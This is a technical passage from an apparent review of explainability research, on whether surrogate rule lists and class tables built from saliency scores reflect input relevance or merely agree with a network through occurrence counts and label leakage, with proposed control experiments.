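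The definition of Shapley values may also contribute. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examined Boolean functions and found cases where a relevant input has a Shapley value of exactly 0, the same as an input that never matters. In 61.75% of the functions, an irrelevant input could rank above a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives an example with four inputs where the only irrelevant one has the largest value. An input is "irrelevant" here if it belongs to no minimal explanation of the case in question, so unlike a baseline input, it may matter in other cases.

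The perturbation methods (KernelSHAP, SHAP-IQ and Feature Permutation) gave especially high GCR fidelity on datasets that combine AND and OR gates, but did rather badly on many others. Methods based on attention or on inner layers, such as GradCAM, did well on most of the other datasets.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also ranked the methods on all their measures together, including those based on masking. A lower average rank is better:

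| Method | AND and OR gates | All three gate types |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 2.44 | 7.13 |
| KernelSHAP | 3.94 | 10.25 |
| Attention | 7.75 | 3.38 |

They suggest that many real tasks resemble the first column. Recognizing an object in a photograph requires several features together, each of which can take many forms, and one object rarely excludes another. This would explain why KernelSHAP and Feature Permutation are popular in practice.

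The evidence for this is thin because only two of the 21 datasets combine AND and OR gates without exclusive-or. In one, the label is true if both inputs of at least one pair are true. In the other, it is true if each of two pairs contains at least one true input. The category for AND gates alone also has two datasets, but an AND of two AND gates is the same function as a single AND gate with four inputs.

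The nine datasets with three gate types also have more inputs than the others, and only they include versions with four values per input. The change in ranks between the two columns could therefore come from the number of inputs as well as from the gates. Schwenke and Atzmueller list the small size of the simpler datasets and their lack of four-value versions among their study's limitations, and caution that the methods may perform differently on other tasks.

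## How a surrogate can agree with the network without using relevance

A surrogate built from saliency scores can also use information other than relevance. A class table stores which input values occurred in each class, which can be enough to classify new cases. The scores can also reveal the network's output through what researchers call encoding: if they vary systematically with the output, a surrogate can infer it from them even when they do not mark the inputs that produced it.

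### Class tables with constant scores

A table in which every score is 1 contains only this record of occurrences. Schwenke and Atzmueller do not report such tables, but their membership formulas are enough to work out how the tables would behave. The calculations here assume four binary inputs, all 16 combinations as training cases, and a network that classifies each one correctly. They also assume that a cell stays at zero if its value or pair of values never occurs in the class.

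With relative averages, as in the earlier AND example, the GTM gets the 15 false inputs right and ties on the true one.

Now suppose the network outputs "true" if exactly one position of the input is 1. Both values occur at every position in both classes, so every cell of the GTM is 1 and the two classes tie on all 16 inputs. The FCAM does better because two 1s never occur together in the "true" class. An input with k ones contains k(k − 1) such pairs, counting each order separately, so its score for "true" is 1 − k(k − 1)/16. Its score for "false" is always 1. The FCAM therefore correctly classifies the 11 inputs with two or more ones as "false" and ties on the other five.

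Sums contain more information, because with constant scores they count how often each value occurs. In the "true" class of the exclusive-or, each position contains a 1 once and a 0 three times. In the "false" class, it contains a 1 seven times and a 0 five times. The GTM's membership scores are then 1 − k/6 for "true" and (10 + k)/14 for "false":

| Number of ones | Score for "true" | Score for "false" | Network's output | GTM's output |
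|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | false | true |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | true | true |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.86 | false | false |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.93 | false | false |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | false | false |

A plain count is wrong only on the input with no ones. No GTM can reach higher fidelity, whatever its scores, because when the last two inputs are 0, the task is the exclusive-or of the first two, which no GTM can represent.

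The results for all the tables are:

| Surrogate with every score set to 1 | AND | Exactly one input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GTM, relative averages | 15 right, 1 tie | 16 ties |
| FCAM, relative averages | 15 right, 1 tie | 11 right, 5 ties |
| GTM, sums | 16 right | 15 right, 1 wrong |
| FCAM, sums | 16 right | 15 right, 1 wrong |
| Always answering "false" | 15 right, 1 wrong | 12 right, 4 wrong |

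Always answering "false" already gets 15 inputs right for AND, but the tables of sums do better than a constant answer on both tasks. For AND, they also do better than a GTM built from perfect relevance scores, which gets at most 12 inputs right whether it uses sums or relative averages. Adding two baseline inputs does not change the predicted class in any of these cases.

The ANDOR experiments used relative averages, which discard how often a pattern occurs but still show when it never occurs. One of the datasets has one two-input gate of each type under a top AND gate, and 24 of its 256 input combinations are true. In the "true" class, the AND gate never contains a 0, the OR gate never contains two 0s, and the exclusive-or gate never contains two equal values. Every false input breaks at least one of these conditions, and each violation corresponds to an empty cell in the FCAM. With constant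 scores, the FCAM therefore classifies all 232 false inputs correctly and ties on the 24 true ones. For a perfect match, real scores would only have to break those ties in favour of "true" and leave the other classifications unchanged.

### Frequency in the time-series tables

In their 2023 study of time series, Schwenke and Atzmueller first write the membership formula using P(v | c, i), the probability that symbol v appears at position i in class c. They then replace these probabilities with the saliency values in the GTM, assuming that the values approximate the probabilities. If every saliency score is 1, a summed cell equals this probability times the number of cases in the class, which cancels when the formula divides by the largest reachable sum. A table of plain counts therefore gives the exact result that the saliency table is supposed to approximate.

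The advantage of sums on real time series is consistent with this explanation. In the runs with a well-trained network, sums gave higher average accuracy than relative averages for all four ways of merging the attention matrices and all four kinds of table. The FCAM's accuracy was 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points below the network's when it used sums and 12.2 to 16.2 points below when it used relative averages, depending on how the matrices were merged.

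Changing how the attention matrices were merged moved the accuracy of the summed FCAM by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.0 points for the relative averages. All four versions come from the same attention weights, so this is a mild test, but it suggests that the summed table depends mainly on which pairs of symbols are common rather than on the scores. This may be partly because each position's attention weights always add up to 1, so each series adds the same total to the table if the matrices are merged by summing. If the weights were spread evenly, the result would be a table of counts.

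Another sign comes from the badly trained networks. Schwenke and Atzmueller built tables from the networks' attention weights, using the true labels as classes. When they kept the best table for each dataset, the tables were on average 5.9 points more accurate than the networks across all 170 runs. Choosing the best table inflates this figure somewhat, but a table that predicts the labels better than the network must get some of its information from elsewhere, most obviously from the inputs and labels in the training data.

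None of this measures how much of the GCR's fidelity comes from occurrence, because the study has no table with constant scores. The counting task is the closest to a direct check, since equal scores were enough to reproduce the GCR's reported accuracy on it when the training data included every sequence.

### Scores calculated for the predicted class

A GCR uses only the input values of a new case, not its saliency scores. The conditions in Sushil and colleagues' rule lists instead test the signs of the saliency scores in the message being classified. Those scores are gradients of the output for the topic the network chose, so the inputs to the rule learner depend on the topic the rules have to predict.

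Suppose a network classifies messages as space or medicine by adding up one weight per word and converting the total into a probability p of space and 1 − p of medicine. If a word has weight w, the gradient is p(1 − p)w for the space output and −p(1 − p)w for the medicine output. If "probably" has a tiny positive weight, the sign of its gradient for the predicted topic is 1 in every message the network classifies as space and −1 in every message it classifies as medicine. A rule that tests this sign therefore matches the network's classification of every message containing "probably", even though the word has almost no effect on the output.

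With four topics, a single sign reveals less about which one the network chose. In the same kind of network, the sign shows whether the word's weight for the chosen topic is above or below the word's probability-weighted average across all four topics. The sign is positive if the chosen topic is the one for which the word has its highest weight, negative if it is the one with the lowest, and can be either for the two in between. One word's sign therefore narrows down the chosen topic, and the signs of two or three words together may identify it. The hidden layers of a real network complicate this because a word's effect can change from message to message.

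Two of the published rules look like examples of such a leak. One assigns a message to electronics if "just" has a negative score and "don" (from "don't") a positive one. The network classified all 11 messages it covers as electronics. The other assigns a message to medicine if both words have negative scores, and it is right about all four messages it covers. Both rules require the same two words, so the presence of those words alone could not separate the messages. Function words may matter to the network, as Sushil and colleagues conclude, but "don" could also have different signs because one gradient belongs to the electronics output and the other to the medicine output.

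In the electronics list, three of the 15 rules contain a negative sign, and they cover 50 of the 298 messages that the list assigns to electronics. Positive signs can leak the topic too. The researchers compared weighted with unweighted inputs, using the true topic instead of the network's choice both as the rules' target and in the gradients. With unweighted inputs, the first electronics rule requires "circuit" and covers 55 messages, of which 53 are about electronics. With weighted inputs, the first rule requires a positive score for "circuit" and covers 53 messages, all about electronics. "Circuit" probably had a negative score in the other two messages because it lowered the output for their true topic. If so, the weighting used the labels to remove the two exceptions.

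Sushil and colleagues attribute the 2% gain in F-score from weighting to the network's ability to generalise, but the labels contained in the signs could have produced the same gain. The gain is small, which suggests that RIPPER-k made little use of the leaked labels in this run, and none of the electronics rules learned from the weighted inputs contains a negative sign. But this is weak evidence about the fidelity of 0.80, because those rules had a different target and were learned from different messages. Calculating the gradient of the electronics output for every message, whichever class the network predicted, would have removed the direct link between the signs and the labels.

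The same group's later work on artificial medical records used only two classes, so the signs could come closer to revealing the class. Leakage is therefore one possible reason the rules there matched the networks almost perfectly, even though many of the top-scored words did not determine the label.

### Retraining on masked inputs

Encoding can also mislead tests that use neither rules nor tables. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which trains a new network on the masked data because an already trained network can respond unpredictably to masked inputs. If the new network is still accurate, the inputs left visible supposedly contain the information the task needs.

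However, the new network receives the pattern of the mask as well as the visible values. Take again the machine with two temperature readings, where the original network outputs "alarm" only if both are high. Suppose a saliency method gives the first reading the higher score whenever the output is "alarm", and the second reading the higher score whenever it is "normal". Masking the lower-scored reading leaves:

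| Readings | Visible after masking | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | first reading: high | alarm |
| high, low | second reading: low | normal |
| low, high | second reading: high | normal |
| low, low | second reading: low | normal |

The scores pass the test because they encode the output, so a retrained network can be right every time by checking which reading is missing. In the third row, the only visible value is a high reading, which is no reason to output "normal".

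In images, the mask can leak the class through its outline, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* showed in 2022. If a mask covers everything except a bird-shaped region, a model can identify the bird from the outline even if every visible pixel is the same colour.

### Explanations that learn to encode

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that are especially prone to this. These methods train one model, the selector, to choose a few inputs in each case, and another, the predictor, to classify the case from the chosen inputs. Because the two models are trained together, the selector can learn to determine the class from all the inputs and encode it in its choice of inputs, which the predictor learns to decode.

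One such method, L2X, gave its predictor only one pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy. A single pixel's value says very little about which digit is shown, so the predictor must have relied mainly on the pixel's position.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards signalling the class through the choice of inputs. They assume that the inputs together fully determine the class, that there are no more classes than inputs, and that the objective penalises each additional input chosen. The best solution then chooses at most one input, because that input's position is enough to signal the class. If the inputs leave the class uncertain, different selections can signal different sets of class probabilities.

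Jethani and colleagues also prove that these methods can leave out inputs even when those inputs matter in every case. Their example has 11 inputs. If the eleventh is zero or more, inputs 1 to 8 determine the output, and if it is negative, inputs 4 to 10 do. The selector can pass the predictor whichever group applies and omit the eleventh input, because the choice of group already indicates whether that input was negative. The predictor then gives the right outputs, but the explanation never includes the input that determines which group is used. They suggest that a blood test for heart damage could be such an input in medical records, if its result determines which further examination is informative.

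What is missing in such cases is a requirement that the visible values be sufficient by themselves. Jethani and colleagues write it as

F(y | x_S) = F(y | x),

where x is the full input, x_S the values of the selected inputs and F the probability of each output y. In the alarm example, the equation fails for the readings high, high. If all four combinations are equally common, a high first reading makes an alarm 50% likely, whereas both readings together make it certain.

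Some explanations predict the output better than their visible values should allow. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) traces this excess to conditional dependence. It defines an explanation as encoding if the output still depends on which inputs the explanation selected once their values are known. The alarm example meets this definition because knowing that the method selected the first reading raises the probability of an alarm from 50% to 100%.

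By this definition, a mask can be informative without encoding anything. With perfect scores for a four-input AND gate, all four inputs stay visible if the output is true, and only the 0s stay visible if it is false. The output is therefore always false when fewer than four inputs are visible, and a retrained network could learn this from the mask alone. But any visible 0 already makes the output false, so the mask adds no information beyond the visible values. Because good scores depend on the input values, a mask made from them will usually be related to the class. It is therefore more useful to check whether the visible values would have been enough without the mask.

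Jethani and colleagues designed a test, EVAL-X, to answer this. It trains an evaluator on randomly masked inputs, each with a 50% chance of staying visible. Because the masks are unrelated to the class, the evaluator can learn about the class only from the visible values. It is then applied to the inputs an explanation selected. In the alarm example, the combination of a high first reading and a masked second reading would have appeared equally often in alarm and normal cases during training, so the evaluator could not reproduce the retrained network's perfect score.

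A reply, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), describes two encoding methods that EVAL-X did not detect. One selects words according to how much more likely they are under one label than under the other. On a set of film reviews, 10-word selections gave the evaluator an accuracy of 83.7%, above the cutoff for detecting encoding, and accuracy stayed above the cutoff at every length tested, up to 100 words. The other method takes a majority vote among four models that approximate the evaluator, and it passed on both of EVAL-X's measures from 50 words upwards.

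Selecting words by their association with the label probably works because it picks words whose values point to the right answer. If a network classifies a mixed review as positive, the method can show "wonderful" and hide "dull". An evaluator trained on random masks will then predict a positive review from "wonderful", even if the network's classification did not depend on that word. Values that are sufficient for the prediction therefore do not prove that the words were relevant to the network. Puli and colleagues also report encoding in explanations that a large language model wrote for one task, so encoding is not confined to models trained to select inputs.

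### Leakage on the logical datasets

The methods Jethani and colleagues criticise learn to encode the class because their training rewards it. Gradients, attention weights and Shapley values are not rewarded for this, so it is less obvious that they should leak the class. Schwenke and Atzmueller looked for leaks in their 2024 study, later published as *Evaluating Interpretability using Logical Relations* (2025), and again in the extended study. They applied ROAR to the ANDOR datasets, where the formula can be used to calculate what follows logically from the visible inputs.

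For each case, they masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring baseline input, then trained a new network on the masked data. They compared the new network's accuracy with two calculated figures. The first, logical accuracy, applies the truth tables to the visible inputs and counts a case as correct only if its output can be determined. An AND gate with a visible 0 is false, but one with a masked input and otherwise only 1s is undecided. The second, statistical logical accuracy, also allows informed guesses. If two inputs of an AND gate are masked and the rest are 1, the gate is true in only one of four possibilities, so the best guess is "false".

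If a retrained network beats the statistical figure, it must be using the mask, because that is the only input it receives besides the visible values. The networks were trained on equal numbers of cases from each class, so they should predict the more common class less often than the statistical calculation does. The difference between the network's result and the statistical figure may therefore understate how much information the mask leaks.

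Full Double Class Assignments (Full-DCA) is one of two further measures used to detect the leak in particular places. It counts how often the retrained network gives different outputs for cases whose relevant inputs look identical after masking, so that the difference can only come from the baseline inputs. For example, two cases might both have a high first reading visible and the second reading masked, but differ in whether an irrelevant third reading is visible. Full-DCA needs a cut-off that leaves some baseline inputs visible, so Schwenke and Atzmueller used 1, 0.8 or 0.5 times the average score in each case.

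Minimal-DCA examines one gate at a time. Under a top AND gate, it compares cases in which the output is false only because that gate is false with cases in which the output is true. Suppose the gate is a two-input AND whose inputs are (1, 0) in one case and (1, 1) in another. If the mask hides the second input in both, the gate's only visible input is 1 each time, although the gate is false in the first case and true in the second. A retrained network that still gets both right must be using information from other inputs or their masks.

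Schwenke and Atzmueller report averages over all 21 datasets for networks with 100% test accuracy. The table shows seven of the 14 methods. The first two columns of figures show how many percentage points higher the retrained networks' accuracy was than each calculated accuracy, and the last two are percentages.

| Saliency method | Above logical accuracy | Above statistical logical accuracy | Full-DCA | Minimal-DCA |
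|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 22.3 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Attention | 28.8 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 20.8 |
| LRP-Full | 32.4 | 10.8 | 31.1 | 43.1 |
| Deconvolution | 34.0 | 16.6 | 7.7 | 20.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 38.7 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 31.4 |
| Feature Permutation | 40.4 | 3.5 | 14.3 | 46.1 |
| GradCAM | 52.2 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 39.3 |

For every method, the retrained networks were far more accurate than the visible inputs logically allow. Guessing explains much of this excess accuracy, and nearly all of it for Feature Permutation. For the other methods in the table, between 11 and 21 points of accuracy remain unexplained.

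The size of the leak depends on the task. In the 2024 experiments, allowing for guesses brought the difference close to zero when the top gate was AND or OR, but the difference remained large when the top gate was exclusive-or. In the extended study, Full-DCA was often zero on the simpler datasets, even those with only exclusive-or gates. It was above zero for every method on the datasets that combine all three gate types, but those datasets are also the largest, so their size may be partly responsible. Minimal-DCA was rarely zero on any dataset.

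A low DCA does not rule out encoding. On many datasets, attention had a DCA of zero although its retrained networks exceeded the logical accuracy, so the information must have leaked in some other way. Similarly, deconvolution had one of the lowest Full-DCA figures but a difference of 16.6 points from the statistical calculation.

Schwenke and Atzmueller do not know why the scores encode the class. They suggest that the methods may be biased, that the network's internal values may vary in ways that do not affect its output, or that reducing interactions to one score per input may distort the ranking. Better ranking would have made the problem less likely. They calculate that with ideal scores, one could mask at least 80% of the inputs without losing accuracy on the binary and four-valued datasets with two-input gates, if the top gate is AND or OR. The figure is 40% if the top gate is exclusive-or.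 They also cite earlier work in which more robust training reduced leakage, but argue that an explanation method should work on any network, because robustness is hard to verify.

These leaks undermine retraining as a test of relevance, but they do not seem to explain which methods do well in a GCR. Across the 14 methods, FCAM fidelity has a rank correlation of +0.22 with Full-DCA, +0.25 with Minimal-DCA, and −0.11 with the excess over statistical logical accuracy. None of these is distinguishable from zero with so few methods, and attention, which has the highest FCAM fidelity, has some of the lowest DCA figures. The GCR is partly protected from these leaks because it is not given a mask, and because if a method doubles every input's score in one class, the factor cancels when the formula divides by the largest reachable sum.

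## Tests that separate relevance from agreement

A surrogate built from saliency scores may match its network because the scores mark relevant inputs, because the surrogate's table records which values occur in each class, or because the scores reveal the network's output. One way to tell these explanations apart is to replace one ingredient of the surrogate, rebuild it with the same network, cases, target outputs and settings, and compare the two fidelity figures.

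| Replacement | If fidelity stays the same | If fidelity falls |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs instead of weighted ones | The scores add nothing to the agreement | The scores add information, which may be relevance or a leak of the output |
| Every score set to 1 | The occurrence of values in each class is enough | The unevenness of the scores contributes, though perhaps not their placement |
| Scores shuffled between inputs or cases | It makes no difference which input has which score | The placement of the scores contributes |
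| Scores from a network with random weights | The scores need not reflect anything the network learned | Fidelity depends partly on what the network learned |

### Unweighted inputs and constant scores

For the newsgroup rules, the unweighted version would give the rule learner the same 1,000 words and the same target, but record only whether each word is present. Sushil and colleagues made this comparison only with the true topics as the target, and found a small gain from weighting.

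Even a large gain in fidelity would be ambiguous, because the weighted inputs depend on the topic the network chose. A further version could calculate every gradient for one fixed output, such as electronics, whatever the network chose. In a two-class network that only adds up one weight per word, each word would then have the same sign in every message. The sign would add no information beyond the word's presence, so any advantage of the original weighting over presence alone would have to come from the leak. The fixed-output version could beat presence alone only in a network with hidden layers, where a word's sign can change with its context.

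The scores also influence which words the learner receives. In the later study of hospital discharge notes, the rules built with and without scores used different phrases and recorded them differently. Two more runs would separate these effects. One would record the top-scored phrases only as present or absent, and the other would record the most frequent phrases by score level.

Sovrano's version of RuleSHAP with equal weights comes closest to a constant-score control, but Sovrano used it to test recovery of a planted rule, not fidelity. In their 2025 study of logical datasets, Schwenke and Atzmueller compared their networks with retrained networks and a random forest, but did not build a class table from constant scores. A random forest can show how learnable a task is without showing what the scores add to a table.

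### Shuffled scores

The machine with two temperature readings shows that constant scores are not a sufficient control. With relative averages, its GTM matched the network in all eight cases. With constant scores, it matches in six and ties on the two alarm cases, so the relative averages seem to account for the other two matches.

If the two scores within each case are swapped at random, there are 32 possible results, because only five of the eight cases have unequal scores. In 17 of these results, the table still matches the network in all eight cases. In one of those 17, the scores point to the wrong reading in four of the five unequal cases. In the other 15 results, the table matches the network in six cases and ties on the alarms.

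The tie occurs only if a high reading has the largest stored value at both positions in the "normal" table. Uneven scores often prevent this, even if they are in the wrong places. The improvement from six to eight is therefore weak evidence that the scores identify the right reading.

Each way of shuffling the scores preserves something different. Moving scores between the inputs of one case preserves the case's total. Moving them between cases at the same position preserves the position's average score. If the cases must also have the same output, the shuffle preserves the average for each position and class too, and only the link to the input values is lost. If the cases must also share the input value at that position, a GTM does not change, because it stores only the sum or average of the scores being shuffled. A GTM therefore cannot show whether scores are right for individual cases,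 although an FCAM may change under the same shuffle.

Chlenski and colleagues show how much the choice of shuffle matters. They divided each prompt to a language model into segments, mostly single sentences from the instructions, the passage or the question. They scored each segment by the change in the model's preference between "true" and "false" when they removed it. Before comparing two models' scores, they shuffled one model's scores within groups of increasingly similar segments. The table gives the median squared correlation over 55 pairs of models.

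| Scores shuffled among segments with | All segments | Passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffle | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Nothing in common | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same prompt | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| The same role and position | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same role, position and correct answer | 0.086 | 0.010 |
| The same role, position and correct answer, and the same answer from each model | 0.175 | 0.017 |

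The strictest shuffle leaves an agreement of 0.175, mainly because removing the question moves both models away from the answer they gave. An unrestricted shuffle suggests instead that all of the agreement concerns the content of the segments. For passage sentences, the strictest shuffle leaves almost no agreement, so the agreement of 0.404 there does concern content. A class table needs an equally strict control, because an unrestricted shuffle would also remove differences between classes that have nothing to do with relevance.

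### Scores from a random network

To test whether the saliency scores depend on training, the trained weights can be replaced with random ones while the network's structure and the saliency method stay the same. The surrogate should still be judged by how well it matches the trained network. The scores may not depend on training, since Schwenke and Atzmueller cite earlier findings that many saliency methods are so insensitive that they resemble general edge detectors.

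This control can also show whether the saliency scores leak the chosen class. In the two-class network with one weight per word, the sign of a word's gradient reveals the chosen class even if the weight is random. If researchers calculated the random network's gradients for the classes the trained network chose, a rule that tests the sign of one word's gradient would still match the trained network on every message containing that word. The high fidelity would come entirely from which output the researchers used to calculate the gradient.

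Neither Sushil and colleagues (2018) nor Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) report shuffled scores or scores from a random network.

### Controls for thresholding

Schwenke and Atzmueller also built thresholded GCRs, which use only the scores above a cut-off. In their 2023 study of time series, they based the cut-off on the average attention value over the training set. They intended the cut-off to show that inputs with less attention matter less for classification. However, if fidelity holds up after thresholding, this may be because the table can lose many scores, high or low, with little effect.

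Thresholding should be compared with deleting the same number of scores at random. If each score has a 50% chance of deletion, a cell with ten scores has a 1 in 1,024 chance of becoming empty, and otherwise its relative average stays roughly the same. In a table of sums, all well-filled cells shrink by about half, and this factor cancels when the formula divides by the largest reachable sum. A well-filled table could therefore lose half its scores with little effect on fidelity. There is evidence that the low scores were the right ones to drop only if thresholding preserves fidelity better than random deletion does.

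A drop in fidelity can also mislead, because it can occur when thresholding removes only the scores of irrelevant inputs. In the temperature example, a cut-off of 0.1 removes five scores, each belonging to a high reading that was not the reason for the output "normal". These scores had helped the table balance the two classes. Without them, the table misclassifies the input (low, high), because the input's membership score for "normal" falls from 0.53 to 0.46, below the 0.50 for "alarm". Fidelity therefore falls from 8/8 to 7/8.

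Testing a single cut-off also cannot show whether fidelity would stay stable or fall sharply at nearby cut-offs. A full curve would plot fidelity from no deletion to complete deletion, with random deletion for comparison. The horizontal axis should be the share of scores removed, because a cut-off of 0.1 may remove few scores from one saliency method and most from another. In the 2025 study, Schwenke and Atzmueller used the highest baseline score as the only cut-off in each case for the thresholded GCR, and they report neither a curve nor random deletion. When fidelity fell, they inferred that the baseline scores had helped to distinguish the classes. Random deletion would have shown how much of the fall came from having fewer scores.

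### Comparing responses to changed inputs

A surrogate that passes all these controls may still use its inputs differently from the network. A more direct test is to change an input and compare how the two models respond. Chlenski and colleagues apply this idea to pairs of language models, using an open model as the surrogate for one whose internals may be inaccessible.

The eleven models were four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main dataset, BoolQ, supplied 3,270 yes-or-no questions with passages, which gave 27,516 segments. The study measured agreement at three levels. Prediction fidelity compares the models' preferences for true over false, calculated as log P(true) − log P(false). Attribution fidelity compares how those preferences change when a segment is removed. Mechanistic fidelity compares what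 happens inside the models.

A model's preference is a product z · v, where z is the list of numbers in its last layer and v is the direction that separates "true" from "false". If removing a segment changes z by Δz, the preference changes by

Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v).

The change therefore depends on how far the internal state moves and on whether it moves towards one of the answers. The researchers could measure these only for the five models whose internals they had access to. The table gives the median squared correlation over the ten pairs of these models.

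| What the two models have in common | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Preference for an answer | 0.650 |
| Effect of removing a segment on the preference | 0.399 |
| Attention to each segment | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.843 |
| Direction of the internal change relative to the answers | 0.201 |

The models distributed their attention almost identically, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the other models' removal effects. It explained 20% of the variation in the size of those effects, regardless of direction. Much of the high agreement on the size of internal changes comes from the instructions, whose removal strongly affects every model. When only passage sentences are counted, that agreement falls from 0.843 to 0.599.

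Across eleven models, prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in all 55 pairs. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the median attribution fidelity was 0.168, compared with a prediction fidelity of 0.719. Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement, because it would still have allowed an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 for sentences, about twice the observed 0.451.

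Models that get most answers right have correlated preferences across the whole set for that reason alone. The gap between predictions and attributions therefore narrows among questions with the same correct answer, and reverses among those that both models answered correctly. For questions with the answer "true", the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. For the subset that both models answered correctly, they were 0.214 and 0.559.

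Another experiment changed the instructions instead of removing text. On 400 items from a test of logical inference, more structured instructions raised average prediction fidelity from 0.385 to 0.480. But the agreement in how individual predictions shifted was only 0.092, so improving the match between outputs did little to make the models respond alike.

The procedure also applies to rule lists and class tables, which researchers build from the network itself, but these numbers do not. For a class table, researchers could change one symbol to another valid symbol and compare how much the network's output changes with how much the difference between two membership scores changes. This avoids the artificial blank that masking creates, although the new combination of symbols may still be unusual.

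A rule list outputs only a class, so researchers could record whether each change to the input makes the network switch class and whether it makes the rule list switch. They should report results separately for the changes that switch the network's class. If only 50 of 1,000 changes do so, a surrogate that never switches class would agree with the network on the other 950 and appear 95% faithful.

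The response test needs extra care with the newsgroup rules because their conditions use the network's gradients. If removing a word changes the topic the network predicts, the new gradients are for a different output, and their signs could lead the rules to predict the new topic too. The test would then have the same leak as the original fidelity figure. Internal comparisons don't obviously apply to these surrogates, since a rule list has no layers or attention. They make more sense for rules extracted from a network's individual units.

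Agreement can also vary between cases. Chlenski and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5-14B with GPT-4o and ranked the questions by how strongly one passage sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, the same sentence was most influential for both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave a 63% match in the top third. Ranking questions by Qwen's confidence did not increase the match. So although the GCR's certainty measure identifies cases where the outputs are more likely to agree, it may not identify cases where the reasons agree.

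### Rules that hide race and gender

People can be misled if they judge a network by a surrogate with high fidelity. In an early experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019, *How do I fool you?*) deliberately built rule sets that concealed the features a model used. They worked with records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, each labelled by whether the person had fled or committed another crime.

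Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two desired features. One of its rules classified African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was a set of rules, so the researchers knew exactly what it used and could show it to participants. The model was 83.28% accurate on new cases.

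To explain this model, they adapted MUSE, an existing rule learner that looks for readable, faithful rules. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned a prohibited feature and rewarded the learner for including desired features. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model or one of three explanations, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

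| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with prohibited and desired features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with desired features only | 98.2% | 88% |

Rules that omitted race and gender matched the model almost as often as rules that included them, but participants trusted the model far more after seeing the rules that omitted them. A warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes did not prevent this. Each group had only about ten people.

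Surrogate rules can match a model's outputs while leaving out features the model uses if other features carry nearly the same information. In the researchers' simplest example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The surrogate's fidelity is 100%, although it uses a different input from the model.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a condition for less perfect cases. A misleading explanation exists if

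L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊.

Here L is the share of cases in which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, and ε_R is the disagreement between the model and the best alternative that avoids the prohibited features. The fidelity lost when the explanation of that alternative must also be acceptable to users is ε_A, and the most disagreement users will tolerate is ε₊. If L and ε_R are both 1% and ε_A is 0.5%, an ε₊ of 3.5% is enough.

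A response test would reveal features that the original model uses but the rules omit. Changing only a defendant's recorded race or gender changes the model's output in some cases, but can never change the output of rules that mention neither. In the example with equal inputs, changing x₂ alone likewise changes the model's output but not the rules' output. Ordinary fidelity cannot detect this difference because the two inputs are always equal in the data.

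These surrogates were designed to mislead and did not use saliency scores. But a learner not designed to mislead could make the same substitution, because the fidelity formula does not favour the inputs the model actually uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani proposed two remedies: causal explanations, and letting users question the explanation, such as by asking how the model treats different races. The 2026 removal tests on language models measure causal effects of the kind the first remedy requires. Of six other participants who could explore explanations by questioning them, only one trusted the model.

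### The practical case for fidelity

Fidelity remains useful because it requires only the outputs of the two models on the same cases, without knowledge of which inputs are relevant or access to the network's internals. Response tests require many more model runs. Scoring the BoolQ questions once takes 3,270 runs per model, but removing each segment in turn raises the total to 30,786. There were 476,154 possible single-word removals, so Chlenski and colleagues sampled only 10,000.

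High fidelity also limits how much a surrogate's accuracy can differ from the network's. One model can be right where the other is wrong only on cases where they disagree, so the difference in accuracy cannot exceed the share of disagreements. The rules with only desired features had 98.2% fidelity to a model that was 83.28% accurate, so their accuracy on those test cases must be between about 81.5% and 85.1%. This guarantee is useful to someone who only needs a simpler model with similar predictions, as long as future cases resemble the test cases.

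Low fidelity shows that a surrogate explains some of the network's decisions incorrectly, whatever inputs it mentions. If a rule list matches a network in 80% of cases, then in the other 20% it gives reasons for an output the network did not produce. The cause may be the surrogate's form rather than the saliency scores, as with Eshbaugh's straight line fitted to a curve.

Fidelity can also help to choose between candidate surrogates. Across the 55 pairs of language models, prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.94, so pairs that agreed more on outputs usually also agreed more on the effects of removal. The models ranged from a very small one that often disagreed with the others to large ones from the same family, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. Among the 14 saliency methods on the logical datasets, however, those with higher GCR fidelity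 did not miss fewer relevant inputs.
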